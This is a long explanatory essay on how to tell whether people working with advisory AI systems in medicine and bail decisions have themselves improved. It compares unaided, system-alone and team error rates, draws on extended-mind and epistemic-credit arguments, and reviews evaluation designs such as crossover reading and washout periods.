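# Whether fewer errors by a person working with an advisory system show that the person has improved, and how to measure each

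## Three error rates: the person alone, the system alone, and the two together

An advisory system gives a person a recommendation, an alert, a score or selected information about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists work with software that marks suspicious regions on a scan, some American judges see a risk score before they decide on bail, and doctors in online primary care can see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Suppose a clinic adopts such a system, its doctors make fewer errors over the following months, and the manager reports that the staff have become better at diagnosis. The manager may be right or wrong, because the doctors had the system's help and nobody has checked how they would now do without it.

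Researchers often word their results the way the manager does, as improvements in the person. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians who consulted a customised language model scored higher on diagnostic cases than clinicians with conventional resources, by 9.9% when the model gave the first opinion and 6.8% when it gave the second. It concludes that such a model can improve "clinician diagnostic accuracy". *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that junior radiologists in Singapore "had improved accuracy", from 75.8% to 78.9%, but they achieved the higher figure while reading mammograms with AI assistance. This wording is harmless if readers remember that the higher scores were achieved with the system's help.

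The decision-maker is the person who makes the final decision, with or without help. The distinction between advising and deciding has some legal weight in the United States. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the conditions under which software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation.

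### What counts as an error

An evaluator counts errors by comparing answers with a reference standard, which comes from the best available method for finding out whether a patient has the condition. For a scan, the reference standard might be a biopsy, a later scan or the judgement of a panel of clinicians. The best available method may still be poor, and *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic tests, reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of error. In a dental example from *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, one label for disease at the root tip identified only 27% of the cases that examination of the tissue confirmed. Judged by that label, a dentist who correctly identified one of the other 73% would have made an error.

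The reference standard must also be independent of the people and the system under test. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), written for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, warns that results will be biased if the clinicians who establish the correct answers are also the clinicians whose readings count in the study. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of 102,059 online consultations. Because they had access to the list when they chose, the figure measures their agreement with the AI and should not be read as the AI's accuracy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses a better standard, the majority view of three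 independent adjudicators who judged every diagnosis. By that standard, physicians were right in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%).

A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the reference standard has "no", such as a diagnosis of cancer in a healthy patient. A false negative is a "no" where the standard has "yes", such as a missed cancer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to bail. A judge makes a false positive error by requiring a cash deposit from someone who would have committed no crime if released without one. The judge makes a false negative error if someone released without a deposit is then arrested for a new crime.

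Bail decisions are also hard to score because the correct answer is known for only some cases. A judge who demands cash bail never learns what the arrestee would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. People who would not have offended if released without cash bail make up the same share of cases in both arms, apart from sampling error. So if the judge releases more of them without cash bail in one arm, the judge must have demanded it needlessly from correspondingly fewer. An evaluator can therefore estimate the difference between the two arms' error rates without knowing either rate.

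A plain error rate adds false positives and false negatives together as if they mattered equally. Often they do not. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a weighted version:

cost = (false negatives + *w* × false positives) ÷ all cases

*w* is the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, and setting *w* = 1 gives the ordinary error rate. Suppose two clinicians each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 20%. The first has 150 false negatives and 50 false positives, and the second has 50 false negatives and 150 false positives. If a false positive does half the harm of a false negative, their weighted error rates are 0.175 and 0.125, so the second clinician is safer. The numerical example below uses the ordinary error rate for simplicity, but a real evaluation should also report the two kinds of error separately.

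### The three rates

The unaided error rate is the share of cases a person gets wrong when working without an advisory system. The system-alone error rate is the share that would be wrong if the person always followed the system's recommendation. The team error rate is the share the person gets wrong when working with the system.

The system-alone rate is usually hypothetical, since few clinics let software issue diagnoses without a doctor. An evaluator can still compute it by comparing the system's stored recommendations with the reference standard. FDA recommends a measurement of this kind for software that marks scans, called "standalone performance", which is how the device performs with no clinician interacting with it. A system that produces only a score or a selection of information has no system-alone error rate until someone sets a rule for converting its output into a yes or no.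 The Dane County algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, comes with such a rule, a fixed formula that combines its three risk scores with other information to produce a recommendation for or against cash bail.

All three rates have to come from the same cases or from equally hard ones. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), on testing clinicians with and without detection software, notes that clinicians will probably perform differently on a test set with extra diseased or difficult cases than in ordinary practice. An unaided rate from the ward therefore cannot simply be compared with a team rate from such a test set.

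All the sections below use the same example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, each with a reference-standard answer. Before the system arrives, a clinician works through the cases alone and gets 200 wrong, an unaided error rate of 20%. The system's recommendations are wrong in 100 cases, an error rate of 10%. Once the system is in regular use, the clinician decides the same cases with its recommendations on the screen and gets 130 wrong, a team error rate of 13%. (The example assumes that the clinician remembers nothing of the cases from the first time.) The pair makes 70 fewer errors than the clinician did before, a fall of 35%, but 30 more than the system would have made alone. The example therefore lacks complementarity, which means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the system alone.

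Published experiments have produced this ordering, and others:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-case example | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Diagnosing ear disease from images | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| Classifying images of birds | 19% | 27% | 10% |

The ear figures come from *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, in which the researchers made up the advice and told physicians and medical students that it came from an AI. The advice was wrong on 3 of the 21 images, which gives the 14%. The review and bird figures come from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss these experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They guess that people who are better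 than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. They found signs of publication bias towards studies in which the pair beats the person, which would inflate the 0.64. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that they also found no overall difference between the pair and the better of the two in the studies from 2022–23 alone. The systems in those experiments are also old by now. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and picking the best AI on the team for each question, with hindsight, would have given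 about three quarters. So a pair can do better than either the person or the system alone, but an evaluator has to measure all three error rates to find out whether it does in a particular clinic.

Sometimes the system changes a person's error rate very little. In interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rate with the recommendations and without them. The recommendations alone would have led to more needless demands for cash bail than the judge's own decisions.

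### What the three figures leave open

The clinician's 20% dates from before the system arrived, and nobody has measured it since. The clinician may have learned from seeing the system's recommendations on case after case. Or the clinician may have stopped looking hard at the images, since the system looks too, and lost some skill through lack of practice. The three rates in the example are compatible with either story, and with no change at all:

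| Clinician's own skill since the system arrived | Errors the clinician would now make alone | Errors with the system | Errors the system removes, on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has risen | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Is unchanged | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Has fallen | 250 | 130 | 120 |

The last column is a net figure, because advice can correct some decisions and spoil others. The 150 and 250 in the second column are only illustrations, and nothing in the clinic's records would favour one over the other. The system gets the most credit in the row where the clinician has become worse. If the manager meant that the staff can now diagnose better by themselves (the next section covers other meanings of "better"), the report is true in the top row and false in the other two. Another 10,000 cases decided with the system on the screen would make the 13% more precise, but they would not show how often the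 clinician now errs without it.

An evaluator therefore has four separate questions to answer: whether the pair did better than the person had done alone, whether it did better than the system would have done alone, what produced the gain, and whether the person can now do more alone. In the 1,000 cases, the pair did better than the person but not better than the system, and the other two answers are unknown. The gain might have come from the advice itself, from information the system brought to the clinician's attention, from feedback or from learning. FDA also raises the possibility of an incidental cause, such as the extra time a reader gets in a study where each case is read first without the software and then again with it.

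Which comparison matters depends on who is asking. A hospital deciding whether to keep the system mainly wants to know whether its patients suffer fewer errors than before, at least where law or safety requires a doctor to decide. If the hospital could let the system decide alone, the comparison with the system alone also matters, since in the example the doctor's involvement adds 30 errors per 1,000 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that even then it may be worth keeping a person who does worse on average but catches rare and very harmful mistakes.

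Regulators are usually concerned with how a device performs in use. For software that analyses medical images, American rules require the maker to show that the device "improves reader performance", and the FDA generally considers the same kind of reading without the device the most relevant comparison. A manufacturer can meet that requirement even if users learn nothing from the device.

Someone who trains junior doctors needs to know how well the doctors perform alone and what caused any improvement, so as to keep the part of the system that teaches. An employer whose practice uses the same system can rely on the team error rate, but that rate does not apply at a practice without the system. Someone planning for an outage needs the current unaided rate. If that rate has risen from 20% to 25%, a plan based on the old figure will allow for 200 errors in the next 1,000 cases without the system,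 when it should allow for about 250.

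## What it would mean for the decision-maker to have improved

A manager who reports that the staff have become better at diagnosis may mean any of four things:

- (a) decisions in that post are now better;
- (b) the person can do more without the system;
- (c) the person has become better at using the system;
- (d) the person is as able as before but has better material to work on.

A post is a job and what comes with it, including the advisory system and the usual mix of cases. Material is any advice or evidence the system shows the person. Some of the claims can be true together. For example, a clinician may have learned something and also have better material, in which case the material explains only part of the gain.

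| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Decisions in the post are better | On equally hard cases, the team error rate is lower than the error rate before the system arrived | The rate has not fallen, or the fall disappears once the evaluator allows for easier cases or for the greater harm of some errors |
| (b) The person can do more alone | The person's unaided error rate is lower now than before the system arrived | The unaided rate is the same or higher |
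| (c) The person uses the system better | With the same version of the system and the same unaided skill, the team error rate falls as the person gains experience | The team rate stays flat, or falls only because the system or the person's unaided skill has improved |
| (d) The person is as able as before, with better material | The unaided rate is the same as before, and the gain appears as soon as the person has the material | The unaided rate has moved in either direction, or the gain appears only after practice |

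A study too small to detect a change can't rule one out. If a clinician with a true error rate of 20% is tested on 100 cases, the measured rate will often be off by four percentage points or more by chance alone, so the test could easily miss a real improvement to 15%.

The running example supports claim (a), since errors fell from 200 to 130, but that support depends on which errors remain. Suppose the 200 were 100 missed diseases and 100 false alarms, the 130 are 120 missed diseases and 10 false alarms, and a false alarm does a fifth of the harm of a missed disease. The weighted error rate has then risen slightly, from 0.120 to 0.122, and decisions in the post are no better. The example provides no evidence on the other three claims. To support claim (c), for instance, an evaluator would need team error rates from at least two periods, say 150 errors per 1,000 in the first month and 130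 in the sixth, with the same software throughout and a clinician whose unaided error rate was still 20%.

### How a tool changes the task

In *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered*, Cole and Griffin (1980) used pencils and rifles to distinguish better results from improvement in the person. They were objecting to a metaphor psychologists used at the time, that writing and mathematics "amplify" thought. An electronic amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its shape. If a pencil amplified memory in that sense, a person with a pencil would remember more, but in the same way as before.

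A sixth grader with a pencil will produce far more words from a long list than a college student without one, because the child writes the words down and reads them back while the student has to remember them. Cole and Griffin write, "The pencil did not 'amplify' a fixed mental capacity". It restructured the activity in a way that raised the number of words produced.

Cole and Griffin compare two groups of hunters who are equally good at finding deer, one with rifles and the other with bows. The group with rifles will shoot more deer, but nobody would infer that its members would still be better at killing deer without the rifles. Cole and Griffin thought psychologists made this inference about "tools of the intellect" when they credited people who could read and write with a general mental power that they would keep without pen and paper. A manager who concludes from a lower team error rate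 that the doctors have become more capable makes the same inference.

Cole and Griffin concede that using a tool may teach a person something. A bow hunter has to get close to the deer and may learn to approach unnoticed, a skill the hunter keeps without the bow. Similarly, a radiologist whose software keeps marking one corner of the lung may start to look there unprompted. The rifle argument therefore removes one bad reason for believing claim (b) without refuting it, and the claim still has to be tested with the person working alone. Cole and Griffin expected such effects to be narrower than their colleagues supposed. People who hear that a canary is in a cage and that the cage is on a table often later "recognise" a sentence they never heard, that the canary is on the table. In Liberia, Cole and Griffin's group found that adults who could read made this mistake as often as adults who could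 not.

Claim (d) is that when a tool restructures a task, the task may become easier while the person's ability stays the same. Cole and Griffin describe an experiment by Ward and Jenkins, who asked people to work out whether seeding clouds causes rain. Some people learned, one day at a time, whether clouds had been seeded and whether it had rained. Fewer than one in five of them reached the correct conclusion. Others saw the same information in a two-by-two table, and nearly all of them got it right. The people with the table did better because they did not have to remember a long series of days, not because they had become better at reasoning about causes.

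Norman's 1993 chapter *The Power of Representation* gives a purer case, because readers can try both versions of the task themselves. Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. One player has 8, 4 and 5, the other has 2 and 3, and it is the second player's turn. Most people need some arithmetic to find the right move. If the digits are arranged in a suitable three-by-three square, the game becomes noughts and crosses, and people can see at a glance that the second player must take the 6. An evaluator who gave half a class the arithmetic version and the other half the square would find very different error rates among equally able pupils. Norman also reports that the psychologist Ruth Day rewrote a stroke patient's list of six medicines as a grid of medicines and times of day. People using the grid worked out more accurately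 what to take and when.

Norman's earlier essay, *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991), distinguished two points of view on such aids. From the point of view of the system, meaning the person and the aid together, a checklist improves memory. From the person's point of view, it replaces one task with several others: drawing up the list, remembering to consult it, and reading it correctly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins similarly held that a shopping list helps by calling on different skills and leaves memory unchanged.

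The same holds for the clinician in the example. Before the system arrived, the clinician's task was to diagnose 1,000 cases. Now the clinician must also read 1,000 recommendations and decide which to trust. The 20% and 13% error rates both measure how often the final diagnosis is wrong, so they can be compared for claim (a). But they measure the clinician's performance on two different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much the clinician has improved.

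### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Teachers face the same problem when pupils use computers. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (*Partners in Cognition*, 1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person uses it, from effects *of* it, which show up later when the person works without it. They argued that both depend on "mindful engagement". A person who pays no attention to what the machine is doing will gain little while using it and retain little afterward.

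Better decisions in the post and gains that come purely from better material are both effects *with* the system. Greater unaided ability is an effect *of* the system. Claim (c) fits neither heading well. A clinician who has learned that the software tends to miss small fractures has changed in a lasting way, which resembles an effect of the system. But the change shows only when the software is running, so a test of the clinician alone would miss it. An evaluator who has only these two headings may therefore record that the clinician learned nothing.

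There is good evidence that using a tool well is a skill in its own right. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) criticises the "fingertip effect", the belief that people will take advantage of a tool as soon as it is within reach. Studies of word processors found that students used them mostly to correct spelling and make small changes of style. Experienced writers used the same software to reorganise whole texts, which they had already been doing by hand with more effort. Their advantage may have come from what they knew about writing and not from practice with the software, so an evaluator testing claim (c) has to hold unaided skill constant.

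An effect of a technology can also be harmful, leaving the person less able than before. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) brought together more than 500 empirical studies of risks and negative associations, but they describe the evidence on generative AI as initial. Nobody can yet assume that unaided skill at a particular clinic has either fallen or risen.

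Salomon and colleagues also asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. They proposed two ways to answer this: a *systemic* evaluation, which looks at how well the person and machine perform together, and an *analytic* one, which looks at what each contributes. For education they leaned towards the analytic evaluation, because people will meet new problems for which they need "an independent and capable thinking mind". They accepted that what people retain might no longer matter if intelligent tools were available everywhere, but in 1991 they thought this was some way off.

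Pea (1993), in *Practices of distributed intelligence and designs for education*, argued against requiring pupils to master everything unaided first, because this keeps many of them from ever reaching the interesting problems. He pointed out that schools let pupils use pencils as memory aids, and that hardly anyone outside school works without tools or colleagues. He accepted that pupils who reach advanced work with the help of a tool may understand less of what lies beneath it. In medicine, Pea would count it as a real gain if a junior doctor could safely handle harder cases with the system than without it, and patients would too.

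The dispute is mostly about which result to aim for. Both sides accept that performance with the tool can rise while ability without it stays the same, and neither gives a reason to report one as the other. But Pea's position challenges the whole idea of testing the person alone if one also assumes that the tool is part of the person.

### Whether the tool can be part of the thinker

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers supplied that premise in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argue that if two processes do the same work, it should not matter that one of them happens outside the skull. In their best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that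 address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold apply the idea to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019). They stress that it is a strong claim, because it makes the tool part of the mind itself rather than just an aid to it, as coffee might be. To count as part of the mind, the tool must be a constant in the person's life, easy to reach and reliable. They call such a tool a cognitive extender, and write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E and A[∅] for the same person without the tool.

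Someone who holds this view has a serious objection to claim (b). A clinician may have used the same system on every case for five years and built a whole way of examining patients around it. Testing this clinician without the system means testing a way of working that nobody in the clinic uses any more. A poor result would describe a damaged agent, as would Otto's score on a memory test after someone had taken his notebook, or Inga's after a blow to the head. Calling the unaided figure the clinician's "real" ability assumes that nothing outside the skull is part of the clinician, which is the point in dispute. Perkins gives the objection a practical form in his "equivalent access hypothesis", which holds that what counts is how readily a person can get at knowledge and use it, regardless of whether it is in the head or in a well-organised notebook.

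Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender requires that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the tool is absent. If the clinician in the example returns to a 20% error rate without the system, the whole effect is lost, and the system meets this part of the definition. If the clinician's error rate alone is now 25%, more than the whole effect is lost, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. At 15%, the clinician has kept part of the benefit, which they would call internalisation. On this view, one should expect a return to 20% when the tool is part of the thinker, and it does not count as a failure.

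Most advisory systems probably do not qualify, though. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto accept what the notebook contains automatically, as people accept their own memories. A clinician who accepted the recommendations that way would make the same 100 errors as the system. The clinician in the example made 130, so the clinician overruled the system in at least 30 cases where it was right, treating its recommendations as one treats a colleague's opinion. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use a separate symbol, A + E, for a person and a machine that collaborate without merging, and they do not count a translation program that simply returns a finished text as an extender. A system that produces a diagnosis for every case by itself looks much more like that program than like Otto's notebook. Software that sharpens an image as the radiologist navigates it is more likely to qualify.

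Even if some systems do qualify, three ordinary facts about clinics make it hard to say that the *person* has improved.

One problem with counting the tool as part of the person is that colleagues share it. If forty clinicians use the same system and the manufacturer corrects a fault, all forty become better diagnosticians at once, including any who are away from work. A defender of this view can accept that, since Clark and Chalmers saw no objection in principle to minds that overlap. But it doesn't help anyone choose which of the forty should train the others. That choice has to rest on what differs between them, such as how each one uses the system and what each could do without it.

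Outages are a weaker objection than they look. Inga cannot recall the address while she is asleep, yet nobody concludes that her memory is not hers. A system that fails in one case in a hundred is arguably reliable enough, and the failures barely affect the average. The clinician would make about 130.7 errors per 1,000 cases overall with an unaided error rate of 20%, and about 131.2 with an unaided rate of 25%. But while sleep and forgetfulness tend to be spread evenly over cases and people, an outage affects everyone in the building at once. The yearly average does not show that every decision during those hours depends on unaided skill.

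Replacing the system raises a stronger objection to the view that it is part of the clinician. A hospital can change supplier overnight, and the new system may be wrong about different cases. On this view, the change would produce a somewhat different clinician, perhaps better or perhaps worse, even though the clinician had done nothing. What the clinician had learned about the old system's weaknesses may now mislead them. Brains change too, but suppliers do not replace them. The sentence "this clinician has improved" is usually meant to support a prediction about the clinician next year or in another hospital, and it cannot do so if its truth depends on which system the hospital buys.

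Clark and Chalmers may still be right about the mind, but these difficulties show that the evaluator need not settle the question. A runner's heart and lungs are parts of the runner, and neither can run, yet a physiologist can still find out which of the two has improved over a season. In the same way, an evaluator may grant that the system is part of the clinician and still ask whether the change took place in the system or in the rest of the clinician. Driving licences show how to report the answer, since a person who sees well enough only with glasses gets a licence to drive with glasses. A certificate of diagnostic skill could likewise name the system, and its version, with which the person achieved the score.

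Hernández-Orallo and Vold leave open whether students should take examinations with or without their extenders. But they similarly recommend that people be able to stop using an extender without being disabled by the loss, and that whoever certifies such a tool pay special attention to what happens when it changes or stops working. So there is reason to test the person alone even under the theory that counts most strongly against doing so.

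Perkins generally does not mind where knowledge is kept, but he makes an exception that helps to decide what to test. Facts and formulas can stay in the tool, but people should themselves have what he calls higher-order knowledge, such as how to approach a problem and what counts as a good justification in a field. They use it constantly, it changes slowly, it takes up little room, and they need it in places where they do not have the tool. A clinician loses little by forgetting a dosage table that is always on the screen, but still needs to be able to tell when a diagnosis does not fit the patient, even while the system is working, because nobody else is there to notice a bad recommendation.

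### Whether a correct answer is to the person's credit

Epistemologists have a related debate about individual answers. On one popular account, a person knows something only if they deserve credit for being right, meaning that their own ability explains the success. Someone who guesses correctly deserves no credit.

Jennifer Lackey argued against this account in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). In her example, Morris arrives at the Chicago railway station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and gives him perfect directions. Lackey says that Morris now knows the way, but that he is right because of the stranger's knowledge of Chicago and hardly because of anything about himself. Either people can know things without deserving credit for them, or the standard for credit is so low that lucky successes also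 meet it.

Duncan Pritchard responded, in several works from about 2010, by weakening the requirement that a success be primarily due to the person's ability. On his view, knowledge requires only that the person's ability contribute significantly to the success and that the success not be a matter of luck. Morris can pass this test, since he chose a sensible person to ask and would presumably not have believed absurd directions. In one of Pritchard's examples, a man called Temp reads the temperature off a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp fails the test because his ability contributes nothing to his being right, even though he is right every time.

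A clinician with an advisory system can be anywhere between Morris and someone who diagnoses unaided. Suppose the clinician would have missed a fracture, but sees the system's recommendation, looks at the image again and finds it. On Lackey's description, most of the credit isn't the clinician's. On Pritchard's weaker standard, the clinician may well deserve some, because it took skill to check the recommendation and see that it was right. A clinician who clicks "accept" on every case would be right 90% of the time in the example, but it is hard to name an ability of the clinician's that would explain that.

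This helps with claim (c), since it identifies what a person who uses the system well contributes, which is judgement about when to trust it. It cannot establish claim (b), or any claim about improvement, because a person earns credit for a single success at a particular time. The clinician who checked the recommendation so carefully could have done so on the first morning with the system, before having time to learn anything. A clinician who has become much better over the year may deserve no credit for today's correct answer if it was a guess.

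### Dividing the credit by arithmetic

Gavriel Salomon, one of the three who distinguished effects with a technology from effects of it, later doubted that anyone could divide the credit for a joint result between the partners. In an extract reprinted by New Learning Online as *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, he gives the example of a physician who reaches a diagnosis with an expert system, and says that such a product "cannot be attributed solely to one or another partner". Pea made a related objection that analytic evaluation treats a task as a fixed quantity of work to share out, when the tool may have changed the task itself.

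Game theory nevertheless has a standard method for dividing a joint result, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each partner's share is the average change in the result when that partner is added, taken over every possible order of adding the partners one at a time. With two partners there are only two orders. In the example, the clinician alone is right in 80% of cases, the system alone in 90% and the two together in 87%. With neither, the decision would be a coin toss, right in 50% of cases, so the two together gain 37 percentage points over guessing.

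| Order of arrival | Clinician adds | System adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, then system | 80 − 50 = 30 | 87 − 80 = 7 |
| System first, then clinician | 87 − 90 = −3 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 13.5 | 23.5 |

The two shares add up to exactly 37, and the method treats the clinician and the system alike. These would be advantages if two departments were splitting the cost of a project according to what each contributed. The method also requires only the error rates that an evaluator should have measured anyway and a figure for guessing.

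For deciding what to do, the average is less useful than the entries above it. If a hospital already has the system and is deciding whether to keep a clinician in the loop, the relevant figure is −3, the change from adding the clinician to the system. The average of 13.5 points suggests that the clinician should stay, but it is positive only because it gives equal weight to the order in which the clinician comes first, before the system is added. Separately, the clinician and the system would gain 30 and 40 points over guessing, or 70 in all, but together they gain 37. The formula subtracts half of the missing 33 points from each, which is a convention about fairness that no observation of the clinic could show to be correct.

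The shares also depend on the baseline. If 70% of the cases are really "no", always answering "no" would be right 70% of the time, which makes it a more sensible baseline than a coin flip. Switching to this baseline lowers the clinician's share from 13.5 to 3.5 points and the system's from 23.5 to 13.5, even though everyone's decisions stay the same.

The shares don't show whether the clinician has improved, because the formula divides a level of performance, and improvement is a difference between two dates. The 80% in the calculation dates from before the system arrived, so the clinician's share is 13.5 points whether the clinician could now manage 85% alone or only 75%. Recalculating the shares a year later with fresh measurements would not settle the question. The clinician's share would rise to 16 if the clinician's unaided accuracy had gone up to 85% and everything else had stayed the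 same, but also if the clinician alone were still at 80% and the accuracy of the pair had gone up to 92%. It would fall to 12.5 if the clinician had not changed but a new system were right in 95% of cases and the pair in 90%. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs the clinician's unaided accuracy at both dates, and the shares add nothing to those two figures about the clinician's own ability.

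## How to compare a person working alone with a person working with a system

When an evaluator compares a person working alone with the same person working with a system, the only difference should be whether the person has the system's help. This is hard to arrange because people remember cases they have seen, learn as they go, talk to colleagues and see different patients from one month to the next. The evaluator has to decide what to randomise, in what order to show people the case and the advice, and how to find out which answers were right.

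### What to randomise

An evaluator can let chance decide which cases come with advice, which people have the system, or which sites install it.

In the Dane County bail experiment, cases were randomised, each with a 50% chance of coming with a recommendation. The same judge decided the cases with and without one, so differences between judges cannot explain a difference in the decisions. With enough cases, randomisation also spreads the hard ones evenly between the two groups.

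The weakness of this design is contamination. What people learn from the advice in one case may affect how they decide the next case without it. In the 1,000-case example, such a trial would show a gain of two percentage points if the clinician's unaided error rate had meanwhile fallen to 15%, and 12 points if it had risen to 25%. Both figures would correctly measure how much the advice now helps this clinician, but neither would measure the change since the system arrived.

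Randomising people avoids this, since those in the control group never see the advice. But people differ in ability. If clinicians' unaided error rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points and an evaluator assigns ten clinicians to each group, the groups' average error rates will differ by more than two points in over a third of trials before anyone has used the system. The evaluator can reduce this problem by recruiting more clinicians, or by testing everyone alone beforehand and comparing how much each group changes. Giving each clinician more cases will not solve it. The evaluator should also give both groups the same cases or allocate patients at random, because otherwise one group may have easier patients.

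Colleagues in one department talk to each other, so the control group may pick up what the others have learned from the system. Randomising whole hospitals prevents this, but hospitals differ in patients, staff and equipment, and few trials can include many of them. With six hospitals, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the system, so there is a one in 20 chance that the three best hospitals will all get it, which could make a useless system look useful.

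Randomising cases is usually the most efficient way to find out what advice adds for someone who already uses the system. An evaluator has to randomise people or sites to find out whether months of use have changed what people can do alone, because the same person cannot be in both the group that used the system and the group that did not.

### The order of reading

With stored cases such as scans, one person can decide each case both alone and with advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) covers 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays under three designs. Of these, 159 read some cases with AI and different cases without it. Another 33 read every case both ways, in separate sessions. The remaining 35 read 50 cases unaided and then reviewed the same cases with AI, so any gain in that group combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

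In a sequential design, the person gives an answer, sees the advice immediately and then gives a final answer. This takes only one session, and because the two answers are minutes apart, the person's day-to-day inconsistency hardly affects the difference between them. The design adds time to each case, however, and FDA warns that people may put less effort into the first answer because they know they can change it, which makes the system look more useful than it is. FDA suggests withholding advice on some randomly chosen cases and telling the person which ones only after the first answer.

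Committing to an answer first can also make people resist the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

An independent design uses two sessions. In the crossover version that FDA describes, the reader decides a random half of the cases alone and the other half with advice, then switches the conditions for each half in a later session. If the reader is tired in one session, this affects both conditions equally. The main worry is that the reader will remember the cases, so FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks, called a washout, between sessions.

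In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) examined 110 radiology experiments and found 68 that memory could have affected. Among those that reported the gap between viewings, the median was 14 days, and 15 of the 68 showed at least one condition in the same order to every reader. In earlier experiments they cite, readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, while a gap of 50 days was enough to remove any conscious memory of the images.

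Swapping the order for half the readers cancels the benefit of seeing a case a second time, because each condition comes second equally often, but it does not cancel memory of the advice. A reader who remembers the system's answer from an earlier session is no longer working alone, so the gain from the system will look too small. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists always read their 100 cases alone first and then again, within the same week, with the model's prediction. This avoided the memory problem, but the aided reading always had the benefit of a second look. A longer gap between sessions reduces both problems, but people drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants did not come back for the second session after 28 days.

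*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a review of 38 studies of AI for chest images, found that the studies were split roughly evenly between sequential and independent designs. Studies that directly compare the two designs disagree about how much the choice matters.

Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, analysed two studies in which observers read scans unaided both just before using the software and in a separate session. In the larger study, 19 observers looked for polyps in bowel scans of 100 patients. They detected polyps in 51.7% of the affected bowel segments with the software, compared with 48.7% unaided just beforehand and 46.5% unaided in the separate session. The measured gain was therefore 3.0 percentage points in the sequential design (95% interval 1.5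 to 4.6) and 5.2 points in the crossover design (1.2 to 9.3). If the observers had been saving their effort for the second look, the sequential gain should have been the larger one. Obuchowski and colleagues concluded that the designs give similar estimates and that the sequential one may save time and money.

Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, found a larger discrepancy. Three radiologists rated 500 breast ultrasound cases, and the study measured their performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The radiologists averaged 0.75 alone, 0.78 when they saw the system's advice after answering, and 0.82 when they saw it together with the images.

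Barinov and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little difference because of the type of software they used. Software that marks suspicious spots adds to the reader's own list in either order, whereas software that offers a diagnosis may contradict an opinion the reader has already formed. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. All three radiologists did the sequential reading first, so they had already seen every case with the system's advice before the independent reading began. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the system. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, Everett and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction (85% with the AI's opinion first and 82% with it second).

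It is safest to test the system in the order the clinic will use it. The FDA gives the sequential design as an example for software meant only as a second reader, and the crossover design as an example for software that shows its output from the start.

### When the decision affects the reference standard

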